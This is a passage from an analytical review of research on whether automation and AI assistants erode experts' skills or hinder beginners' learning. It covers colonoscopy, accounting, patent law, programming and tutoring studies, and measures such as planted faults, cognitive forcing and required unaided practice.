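The confidence interval for the odds after the software was removed runs from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher than before. That rules out a drop as large as the Polish estimate of 31 per cent, but not a smaller one. Both results could be right, because Pedersen and colleagues didn't count polyps under 5 millimetres, and the Polish doctors may have been missing mainly small ones. The software also gave the experienced Norwegian doctors no measurable help, so they may never have relied on it. This trial had no control group either.

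A longer study from Japan is also reassuring, though its design is weaker. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed doctors at one hospital for three years after it installed the software in half of its examination rooms. In the rooms without it, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and those who had started with low rates stayed about the same. But the doctors worked in both kinds of room, so the study had no group that never used the software. The team also included people who had developed the software, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*.

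Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that the Japanese doctors had found more invasive cancers without the software than with it. They suggested that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team answered that the numbers were small (31 cancers against 16) and that the patients probably differed in ways the researchers hadn't measured. Their defence is reasonable, since the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across and would be hard to miss with or without the software. But it also means that matching the patients didn't make the two groups fully comparable.

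Doctors are more worried than this evidence warrants. In a US survey reported in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), 77 per cent of physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. Yet a literature review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

### Accountants who lost their software

The colonoscopy studies covered months or a few years of part-time use. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Finnish company whose accountants had relied on one program for over a decade. The program calculated the annual depreciation of the company's fixed assets, such as equipment, and filled in the tax forms. This work is complicated in Finland because a company's accounts and tax return can legitimately show different figures. In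 2015 the company replaced the program with a general accounting system that left the accountants to do most of these calculations by hand.

The accountants found that they often didn't know how to calculate or report the figures. Months later, they noticed that the balance sheet didn't add up. The old program had been allocating the differences between the two sets of figures, and nobody had done this since the company got rid of the program. The accountants hadn't asked for the feature in the new system because they hadn't known it existed.

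The evidence is weaker than Lenharo suggests in writing that the accountants "had forgotten how to do several routine work tasks". Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed 16 people, but only two accountants and their manager had used both systems. One of those accountants had never done the work by hand, so she had no skill to lose. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, call this "never-skilling" to distinguish it from deskilling. The evidence for deskilling therefore rests largely on what one accountant said about her own abilities, with no measurement from before the program arrived. Tax rules had also changed in the meantime, so even an accountant who had forgotten nothing would have had to learn the new ones.

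The case is more useful for showing how a loss of skill can stay hidden. The program was so reliable that the accountants had no reason to find out what they no longer knew. They gave little attention to training on new tax rules because they expected the program's makers to keep it up to date. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call this latent deskilling, and it suggests that asking experts whether they have lost a skill is a poor way to find out.

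None of the studies meets the whole standard for showing deskilling.

| Study | Unaided performance before and after? | Comparable cases? | Control group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casner and colleagues | After only | Yes, in a simulator | No |
| Haslbeck and Hoermann | One test only | Yes, in a simulator | Short-haul pilots, who also landed more often |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Yes | Partly | No |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Yes | Partly | No |
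| Okumura and colleagues | Yes | Partly | No |
| Rinta-Kahila and colleagues | No, interviews only | No | No |

Pedersen and colleagues provide the best evidence about experienced doctors, because they planned the comparison in advance and removed the software completely. A better trial would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software, then test both groups unaided.

### The calculator precedent

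The evidence mostly contradicts another fear, that calculators would ruin arithmetic. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, one of 79 classroom studies (1986) and one of 54 (2003). Students who used calculators got better at both calculation and problem-solving.

This body of evidence is much larger than the research on AI and deskilling, but it covers students who were still learning mathematics rather than adults who may lose skills they already have. It is also evidence against a loss of unaided skill only where the students took the tests without a calculator.

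Generative AI may leave its users less to practise than a calculator does. Someone with a calculator still has to work out which numbers to multiply and why, so they keep practising that part of the problem, but someone with a chatbot can hand over the whole problem and get back a finished answer. Margondai and colleagues write that earlier tools took over storage and calculation, while generative AI can take over the composition of thought itself. Rinta-Kahila told Lenharo that generative AI is the first technology to automate thinking and interpretation of this kind.

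Margondai and colleagues treat the idea that experts lose skills they stop using as a hypothesis, and whether it happens depends a lot on how people use the tool. An experienced lawyer who drafts an argument and then asks a chatbot to find weaknesses in it still practises arguing, while one who has the chatbot write the argument and then signs it does not. The calculator studies may be a fair guide only to the first lawyer.

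Evidence from other technologies is also inconclusive. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which people who habitually used satellite navigation had a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years. They also cite a meta-analysis of over 400,000 older adults in which those who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. But cognitive decline may lead people to use less technology, and overall cognitive health differs from professional skill.

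### When does a lost skill matter?

Penttinen argues in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that organisations have to let go of obsolete skills to benefit from automation, but that losing expertise is a problem when workers are still responsible for the task. This applied to the Finnish accountants, because accountants can be legally responsible for the tax reports they prepare.

For the doctors, it depends partly on how often they will work without the software. Suppose it raises the share of patients in whom they find an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points, the average from 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite. Suppose also that relying on it lowers the share by 6 points when it is off. If q is the proportion of procedures without the software, the overall change in percentage points is

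8.1(1 − q) − 6q.

This is positive as long as q is below about 57 per cent. A hospital that nearly always used the software would find more adenomas overall, even if its doctors had lost some skill. But the figure of 8.1 may be too high. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the unaided doctors in those trials may already have been doing worse than they used to, which would make the software look better. In their own clinics, detection with the software was below the original unaided rate. If the software caused the drop, using it more often wouldn't make up for the lost skill.

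Experts may also need a skill while the machine is working. A doctor has to spot a polyp that the software hasn't marked, and an accountant has to notice when a total looks wrong. The Finnish manager was frustrated by the change of systems, but he thought his staff had become better at judging whether a number made sense.

How quickly someone will need the skill also matters. The accountants had time to relearn theirs. They took courses, wrote manuals, copied the layout of the old program's tax form into a spreadsheet and paid the program's makers for advice on the hardest cases. A company in that position may need only a few people who still understand the work, or a supplier who does. A pilot whose airspeed readings fail can't take a course first, so an airline has to make sure every crew can fly without them, whatever practice that requires. It can be less strict about how well its pilots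 tune a radio beacon.

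## Do beginners learn the work when a machine assists them?

Anyone who starts a job with a machine's help could end up like the Finnish accountant who had never done the calculations by hand. A trainee with a good drafting tool can hand in good drafts without knowing what makes them good, so the drafts don't show whether the trainee is learning.

As with deskilling, researchers need unaided tests and a control group to find out whether beginners learn the work. The control group will usually learn something from ordinary practice, so trainees who had the machine may have learned a lot even if they do no better.

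### Patent lawyers

A patent's claims define what it protects, and a careless word such as "must" or "essential" can narrow them needlessly. Junior lawyers usually spend years learning to avoid such mistakes while senior colleagues correct their drafts. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) tested how an AI drafting assistant affects this learning. They randomly gave the assistant to 90 of 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms for three months, while the other 43 worked without it.

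Park's Korean-language summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), describes the tests. The lawyers drafted part of a patent for a fictional invention after about 10 days and another after about 90 days, and those with the assistant could use it. Everyone then worked without AI to correct a draft full of errors. Two attorneys from an outside firm graded the work without knowing who had used the assistant.

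The assistant raised drafting scores by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. A gain of 0.34 would move a typical lawyer up about 10 places in a ranking of 100. Juniors (lawyers with less than seven years' experience) gained more than seniors. On the unaided test, seniors who had used the assistant scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who hadn't. Juniors showed no average gain, although Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that both strong and low scores were more common among those who had used the assistant.

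Autor called AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" in written answers for Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox*. The evidence for the second half of this is thin, because only 24 juniors took the unaided test, and just seven of them had worked without the assistant. If scores varied about equally in both groups, the standard error of the difference would be roughly

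√(1/17 + 1/7) = 0.45 standard deviations.

The margin of error is about twice that, or 0.9 in either direction, so the juniors could have gained or lost as much as the seniors gained. Adjusting for the lawyers' backgrounds might narrow the margin, but probably not enough to show whether the juniors gained or lost.

The test's design may also explain part of the seniors' gain. The researchers used AI to generate the faulty draft, and the lawyers with the assistant had just spent three months reading AI-written text. They may have become better at spotting the kinds of mistakes AI makes, which is a useful skill but narrower than legal judgment.

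Google ran the trial, paid for it and supplied the assistant. It also employs Autor's six co-authors, and all 11 firms do patent work for it. Google told Lichtenberg that the trial was independent research from Autor's fellowship at the company. Blind grading gives some protection against bias, as does Autor's registration of the trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, which listed skill acquisition as an outcome before the results came in. A company selling AI tools would also have little reason to invent the finding about juniors.

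### Programmers learning a new library

Experienced people become beginners again when they learn something new. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who knew the language Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. Half had a chatbot that could write the full solution, and everyone could search the web. All of them then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

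The summary *How AI Assistance Impacts the Formation of Coding Skills* reports that the group with the chatbot averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, while the group without it averaged 67 per cent. The chatbot group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance, but everyone in it completed both tasks. Four of the 26 people without the chatbot ran out of time.

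The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The typical programmer without the chatbot ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical chatbot user. Many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them was practice in what the quiz tested.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the chatbot users into six groups.

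| How they used the chatbot | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to check the code or fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
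| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69 per cent, close to the score of the group with no chatbot. The other 12 averaged about 33 per cent, so they account for nearly the whole gap. But the programmers chose how to use the chatbot, and those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or better at programming. The score of 86 per cent comes from two people.

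Typing out the chatbot's code made no notable difference compared with pasting it in. This counts against the simple remedy of making trainees copy everything out themselves.

The trial is a good test of what people learn from an hour's work, but a poor guide to what they would learn in a job. The programmers earned a flat fee, were told to finish as fast as they could, and had no reason to expect to need Trio again. An employee who will use a library every day has more reason to understand it and more chances to learn what they missed. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with coding agents, which leave the user even less to do than a chatbot does. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

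### Schoolchildren with two kinds of tutor

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested whether the machine's design affects learning. Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. Some used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and others used a version that gave hints and was instructed not to reveal the answer. A control group had only their books and notes. All the students then took an exam on the same material without help.

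During practice, the students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than the control group, and those with the guided tutor scored 127 per cent higher. On the exam, the students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than the control group. The students with the guided tutor scored about the same as the control group.

The 17 per cent here is easy to confuse with the programmers' gap of 17 percentage points. That gap, from 67 to 50, is a drop of about 25 per cent, so the programmers' loss was larger in relative terms.

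The guided tutor avoided the harm and more than doubled students' practice scores, but it did not measurably improve their exam results. Teachers had also supplied the tutor with correct solutions and common mistakes, while the ordinary chatbot got the answer right only about half the time. Some of the harm may therefore have come from wrong answers. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which would remove that part of the harm but make it even easier to copy an answer without thinking.

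### Consultants doing data science

In 2024 the Boston Consulting Group let researchers test whether ChatGPT could help its consultants do work outside their field. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports on the 573 consultants who started the trial, most of whom had no coding experience. Some received ChatGPT and training in how to use it, and the rest received training in websites that data scientists often consult. Each consultant received two of three 90-minute tasks, in coding, statistics and prediction. The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT could help but would get the answer wrong on its own.

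The consultants with ChatGPT outscored the others by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. Both groups then answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and those who had used it did no better. In an earlier version of the paper, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles and colleagues compared the tool to a frame that makes people stronger only while they wear it.

The comparison suits the tasks, but five questions are a crude test of learning. One asked for the chance of three heads in three coin tosses, which many consultants would have known before they started. The control group had also spent up to three hours practising and looking things up, so the tie means that consultants who used ChatGPT learned no more than those who struggled with the tasks without it, though they didn't end up behind as the programmers and schoolchildren did.

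The consultants who had used ChatGPT did become worse at judging the tool. When asked about four problems that GPT-4 couldn't solve, they rated its chances of success 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the others did. Three hours of successful work with the tool had evidently increased their trust in it without teaching them where it fails.

### Customer support when the tool breaks down

The best evidence that beginners can learn from a machine comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), a study of about 5,000 customer-support agents at a large software firm. The agents answered customers' questions by text chat. The company introduced an AI tool that suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore, and the tool sometimes stopped working. Novice and low-skilled agents became 34 per cent more productive, while the most experienced barely changed,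 according to Brookings' *Borrowed expertise*.

The tool had learned from past conversations, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues think it passed on the habits of the company's best agents to newer ones. In the 2025 version of their study, they checked this by looking at outages, when the tool gave no suggestions. Agents still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. The improvement was greater among those who had followed its suggestions closely, which is the opposite of what one would expect if following advice prevented learning.

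An outage is in some ways a better test than a quiz, because it measures how agents do their actual job and they can't prepare for it. But speed is only part of the job, and a faster agent hasn't necessarily learned to diagnose a problem that nobody has seen before. Agents also chose how closely to follow the suggestions, so those who followed them most closely may already have been the most eager to learn.

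Working faster may itself have helped the novices learn. A novice who resolves 34 per cent more problems an hour sees 34 per cent more examples, and so would learn as much per hour as an unaided novice even if they learned about 25 per cent less from each problem. The programmers learning Trio did not get this benefit, because the chatbot barely saved them any time.

### Why do the results differ?

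| Study | Time with the tool | Result without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Up to 35 minutes | Worse than the control group |
| Wiles and colleagues | Up to 3 hours | About the same |
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | 6 hours at most | Worse |
| Bastani and colleagues, guided tutor | 6 hours at most | About the same |
| Autor and colleagues | 3 months | Seniors better, juniors about the same |
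| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Months | Faster than before they had the tool |

The harm appears only in the short experiments, and the gains only in the long ones. Time could be the reason, since people may learn to use a tool more thoughtfully, or pick up later what they skipped at first. But the long studies also took place in real jobs and the short ones didn't, so the comparison can't show whether time or the work setting explains the difference.

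Prior knowledge probably matters too. A senior patent lawyer who reads an AI draft already knows what a strong claim looks like, and can learn from a good sentence or notice a bad one. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) followed 20 professionals and found that the experts more often broke a task into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its work critically, while the novices more often delegated the task, pasted in the result and checked it superficially.

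Yet prior knowledge can't explain everything. In customer support, the novices gained most, and programmers with seven or more years' experience also scored lower on the Trio quiz if they had used the chatbot. General experience may be less useful than knowledge of the specific tool or task. A veteran programmer who has never seen Trio can't tell any better than a beginner whether a line of Trio code is typical.

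The kind of help is another possible explanation. The mathematics experiment supports it best because Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned students to receive hints or answers. But the support agents received finished replies and apparently learned from them. People often learn from good examples if they read them and meet the same problem again. An agent may see the same login fault dozens of times, while the schoolchildren could copy a solution and move on.

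It may also matter whether people ask for the help. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI advice appeared automatically and was nearly always wrong. People suspended judgment 35 per cent of the time without the AI, but only 1 per cent of the time with it. Paying people for accuracy made them more careful, but they still suspended judgment far less often than people without the AI. The support tool also offered suggestions unasked, so automatic advice doesn't always prevent learning, though it may do more damage when it is wrong.

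Faster feedback could explain why the support agents did better. An agent who sends a bad reply usually finds out within a minute, because the customer complains or asks again. A patent lawyer may not find out for years, if ever, that a claim was too narrow. Until then, juniors depend on senior colleagues to correct them, and a tool that cleans up a junior's draft may hide the mistakes that a senior would have explained. None of these studies measured how much correction the trainees received, so this explanation is a guess.

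### Taking the answer

Even trainees who know that they learn more by working things out may have good reason to take the machine's answer. *The Capability Transfer* sets out a model in which people build expertise only through unassisted practice. If the machine is usually right, following its advice is the sensible choice in each case, but someone who always follows it never gets that practice. Ma and colleagues likewise found that people tended to complete fewer tasks when they worked in ways that preserved their understanding. The difference isn't always large, though. The programmers who asked the chatbot only about concepts took 22 minutes on average, two and a half minutes more than those who had it write everything.

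Suppose, with invented numbers, that a junior lawyer working alone gets 80 per cent of claims right, the AI gets 95 per cent right, and 200 claims of unaided practice would teach the junior to catch half of the AI's errors. During that practice, the junior gets 40 claims wrong, 30 more than the AI would have. Afterwards, the junior's checking prevents 2.5 bad claims in every hundred, so it takes another 1,200 claims to make up for the 30 extra errors.

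If the AI were right 99 per cent of the time, the practice would produce 38 extra bad claims, and the checking would prevent only one in every 200. The firm would need 7,600 more claims to make up for the practice, and the junior might well have left by then. A better machine makes training harder to justify on these terms, which may affect how many juniors firms want to hire. But the calculation applies only if the practice claims go to real clients uncorrected. If the junior practises on old files instead, the firm loses working hours but no client gets a bad patent.

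## Which measures keep operators attentive and skilled?

Researchers have tried remedies for different causes of poor performance, mostly in short tests. When a law firm makes its juniors practise on old files, the exercise is meant to address a lack of skill. Similar practice would do little for a pilot who flies well but has stopped checking the autopilot.

### Handing the job back for ten minutes

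Adaptive automation can switch itself on or off during the work, or change how much of a task it does. The US Navy funded early research on it, hoping to keep fighter pilots' workload manageable, but occasionally handing a job back to the operator might also counter complacency. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this over three half-hour sessions in the kind of flight simulation in which operators had shown complacency three years earlier. In the middle of the second session, one group had to take over from the automatic routine for ten minutes and watch the engines themselves. A second group had to do so only if they had been missing too many of the routine's failures, and a control group never took the job back.

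*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of Navy-funded papers, includes an early account of this work, with 18 participants who weren't pilots. During the first 40 minutes, all three groups caught about 35 per cent of the routine's failures. Two groups then took over from the routine, and once it was running again, they caught about 62 per cent. Having everyone take a turn worked about as well as selecting people by their performance, and experienced pilots improved too.

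The benefit shrank over the next 40 minutes, but in another experiment a second turn, half an hour after the first, kept detection above its original level. Even 62 per cent is lower than the 75 per cent or more that people managed when they did all the monitoring by hand. It isn't clear why the turn helped. Ten minutes of watching the engines may have revived people's interest in them, or just reminded people what a malfunction looks like.

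Switching too often seems to harm performance. In another of the Navy papers, people performed worse the more often a steering task switched between them and the machine, although this analysis was preliminary. Their performance dropped less when they chose when to switch.

*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pooled 35 studies of adaptive automation. Adaptive automation improved performance by about 0.35 standard deviations and safety measures, such as the response to failures, by about 0.30. These gains are modest, and they are hard to interpret because some studies compared adaptive automation with fixed automation and others with manual work. None of the studies measured whether people kept their skills in the long run. Two tested people without the automation afterwards. One found a slight decline in manual performance, and the other found no difference from fixed automation. Brief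 periods of manual control may keep operators attentive without maintaining their skills.

### Planting faults for people to find

Airport security officers hardly ever see a real bomb, and people tend to miss things that they rarely see. Many airports therefore use software that inserts images of bombs, guns and knives into the X-rays of 1 to 4 per cent of passengers' bags. An officer who spots something suspicious presses a button and learns at once whether it was a test. If it was, the officer has to examine the bag again without the inserted image.

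Laboratory experiments suggest that planted targets can help people find real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter T among L shapes. Only a tenth of the ordinary displays contained a T. When the experimenters added displays with a planted T and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the real ones and raised no more false alarms. In a later experiment with two letters to find, planting targets raised detection of real letters from 68 to 76 per cent.

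However, when every planted letter was a T, students got no better at finding the other letter, an O. Eye tracking in the later experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen planted most often, and didn't inspect more of the display. By the same logic, if a manager plants rounding errors in an agent's code, reviewers may get better at finding rounding errors but not security holes.

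The experiments also planted targets much more often than airports do. In the first experiment, planting raised the share of displays with a target from 10 to 25 per cent, while airport software raises it from almost nothing to about 3 per cent. Researchers don't fully agree on how planting works. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis, describes earlier experiments in which a short burst of frequent targets made people more willing to report one. But Becker and colleagues found no rise in false alarms, which suggests that their students had become better at searching.

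Most evidence from real airports concerns how well planted images measure officers' skill. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million planted images from one European airport. Officers who found more of them also caught more of the real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through. The scores therefore partly reflect skill, but every officer saw planted images, so the study can't show whether the images improved anyone's detection. Officers found more of them over the four years, but they may have come to recognise the pictures. Buser and colleagues estimate that an airport needs about 125 planted images per officer to compare individuals roughly, and about 480 for the precision that is desirable when someone's job depends on the score.

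Planted images that look fake seem to make the test only slightly easier. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that about one planted image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. They estimated that if the software always aligned the images properly, officers would miss 12.8 per cent of them instead of 11.7 per cent.

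Planting faults also gives reviewers a better reason to keep looking. The hypothetical reviewer who caught 7 of 10 faults also raised about 200 false alarms. If a manager planted 300 more faults and the reviewer caught 70 per cent of them, about half of the reviewer's flags would identify a fault, although only 7 of the 217 faults caught would be real. However, someone would have to invent 300 plausible faults and make sure none of them reached a customer.

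### Showing what the machine is doing

A better display might help an operator regain lost situation awareness. Wickens uses "transparency" both for displays that explain what the automation is doing and why, and for displays that clearly show the raw data it uses.

His main evidence is about raw data. In the air traffic experiment, the controllers who had a side view of altitudes coped better with the aid's first failure. They also answered more questions correctly about the state of the airspace, such as the relative altitude of a particular aircraft, and did slightly better when the aid was working. Wickens hopes that such displays could be a "free lunch" that softens failures without hurting routine performance, as automating less usually does. But an ordinary radar screen shows traffic from above and gives a poor sense of height, so the side view may have helped because it filled this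 gap, and a display that repeats what operators can already see might not help.

Explanations have a weaker record. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting users from manipulative chatbots, cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice. It also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out.

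This is a useful test for a designer. Suppose the agent that repaired the refund program explains its change in three paragraphs about rounding. Checking them could take the programmer as long as finding the fault would have. If the agent instead shows one refund that was a penny too high before the change and correct after it, the programmer can check that in seconds. The programmer would still have to find out whether the change had broken anything else.

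### Deciding before seeing the advice

Some designs counter automation bias by making operators think before they can accept a machine's answer. The most common version requires operators to record their own judgement before they see the machine's output. Such designs are called *cognitive forcing*, and the idea comes from fields like medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

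In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that forcing designs reduced people's reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained the most, though they may have needed the help least. Participants also tended to dislike the designs that worked best. A commentator quoted in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, thinks that doctors and lawyers may accept the extra effort, but that users of consumer products will typically abandon anything that requires it.

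Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in decisions about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The designs were especially ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tests a milder design, which gives people part of an explanation and leaves them to work out the rest. Participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. A full explanation is easy to check in these tasks, so the result fits the five studies above.

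Deciding first takes extra time, because the operator does some of the work the machine was supposed to save. A doctor can note a diagnosis in a few seconds, but a programmer who had to write a repair before seeing the agent's version would have little use for the agent. As a compromise, the programmer could write down where the fault probably lies, then compare that with the agent's diagnosis. This would give some practice at finding faults, but the experiments measured reliance on advice, not whether people stayed skilled.

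### Practising without the machine

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reviews how American regulators have tried to prevent deskilling. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to include hand-flying in ordinary flights and in training. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was not in a good position to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

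As of September 2026, the binding rule requires airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days in the type of aircraft they fly. This is a sensible minimum, but a pilot could meet it without practising the navigation and fault-finding that gave the pilots studied by Casner and colleagues the most trouble.

Nuclear operators face stricter rules. To keep an active licence, they must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, and those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. They also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, in a simulator if necessary. The test is valuable because operators may spend their shifts watching a plant that runs automatically.

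The evidence for these rules comes mainly from studies like Haslbeck and Hoermann's, in which pilots with more recent practice flew more accurately. Those studies didn't assign pilots to practise, so they can't show how much practice is enough. Operators don't have to practise on real cases, though. Gan and Gan cite a meta-analysis in medical education in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training.

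The cost of practice on real cases is easy to work out. Let s be the share of cases that people do unaided, and suppose that each of these takes r times as long as an assisted case. Compared with doing everything with the machine, total time is

(1 − s) + rs = 1 + s(r − 1).

If people do 5 per cent of cases unaided and unaided work takes twice as long, total time rises by 5 per cent. If unaided work takes ten times as long, as it might for a programmer used to a fast agent, total time rises by 45 per cent. The budget also has to allow for any extra mistakes people make when they work unaided.

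Handling five per cent of cases unaided may still give a reviewer hardly any practice at catching serious faults. A reviewer who handles 2,000 cases a year would do 100 of them unaided. If one case in 1,000 contains a serious fault, the reviewer would meet one in unaided work about once every ten years. Planted faults or a simulator could supply many more.

An employer could test whether 5 per cent is enough by randomly assigning people to do none, 5 per cent or 20 per cent of their cases unaided. Everyone would take an unaided test at the start and then every six months for a few years, on new cases with known answers. If the 5 per cent group kept its skill while the group with no practice declined, the practice would be working. If only the 20 per cent group kept its skill, 5 per cent would be too little. If nobody declined, the practice might be unnecessary. The employer would also need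 to set a passing score in advance, since a group can hold steady at a level that was never adequate.

Gan and Gan suggest scoring such tests with a standard measure of how well people tell faulty cases from sound ones:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Someone who catches half of the faults and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound cases scores 0 − (−1.645), or about 1.6. Catching 90 per cent with the same false alarms scores about 2.9. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases has a standard error of about 0.25, so it can easily tell these two people apart. But a fall from 50 to 45 per cent of faults caught would lower the score by only 0.13, so an employer would need much longer tests, or the pooled results of many people, to notice a slow decline.

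### Proposals for people who check AI's work

Gan and Gan also explain why an organisation might sensibly let its people's skills fade. In their model, people and an automatic checker look for errors together, and the organisation decides how much to spend on keeping its people in practice. When the checker gets better, human skill adds less while the checker is working, so the organisation spends less on practice. The table shows their simulation of three organisations that differ only in how good their checkers are.

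| Automatic checker | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| More informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker has stopped routine practice. The model assumes that this organisation foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm from missed errors, so its choice isn't careless. Over the long run it misses 8.8 per cent of errors, compared with 15.0 per cent for the organisation with the worst checker. The danger lies in the first few periods after a failure, especially if an outage coincides with a burst of errors or an attack timed to exploit it.

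A regulator could require the organisation to be able to catch at least half of the errors without its checker. In the simulation, this would raise costs by about 15 per cent for the organisation with the best checker. Cheaper responses to an outage include delaying decisions and flagging more doubtful cases. If the same people accepted false alarms on 20 per cent of sound cases instead of 5 per cent, they would catch 50.6 per cent of errors at the start of the outage instead of 21.5 per cent.

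Retraining people after the checker fails would take too long to protect the first decisions after the failure. In another of Gan and Gan's examples, people lose 10 per cent of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To avoid falling below the required level, they have to start about 37 per cent above it, since 1 ÷ 0.9³ is 1.372.

All these figures come from invented inputs, and the main result depends on the assumption that human skill can substitute for the checker. If a better checker made expert judgement more valuable, for example by finding puzzling cases that only an expert could resolve, the organisation might have reason to train its people more.

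Mitchell and colleagues propose a longer list of remedies for people who supervise AI agents, including planted errors, judgements recorded in advance, regular unaided work, enforced breaks and rotation between tasks. They would also have the software interrupt at important moments to ask users what evidence would change their minds. They report no trial of these measures. Evidence from other tasks supports planted errors and recorded judgements, and breaks restored the attention of Mackworth's watchers, but none of that evidence shows how well the measures work over months of supervising an agent.

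Mitchell and colleagues also suggest monitoring the reviewer. An employer could check whether reviews are getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or whether reviewers still ask for more information when a decision has higher stakes. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance. It might also be easy to defeat, since a reviewer who knows that short reviews look bad can leave the window open while doing something else.

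Gan and Gan have designed, but not run, a trial that could test the central worry that operators lose skill when they rely on automation. Teams would receive an automatic checker in random order, so that at any time some would have used it for longer than others. Researchers would periodically remove the checker and measure how many errors each team caught without it. They would also assign extra training at random, to see whether it could replace the practice teams lost by using the checker.

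## Does a person working with a machine outperform either one alone?

Keeping operators attentive and skilled takes time and money, which is easier to justify if a person and a machine together do the job better than the machine alone. Most studies of assistance instead test for human augmentation, which means that a person with a machine does better than the person alone. Synergy is harder to achieve because the pair has to do better than either one alone.

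In one experiment, people trying to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones were right 55 per cent of the time on their own and 69 per cent of the time with advice from an AI program. The advice helped, but people using it still did worse than the program alone, which was right 73 per cent of the time. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) cite this experiment in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* and argue that most people who talk about combining humans and AI are hoping for synergy, since otherwise they would just use the better of the two.

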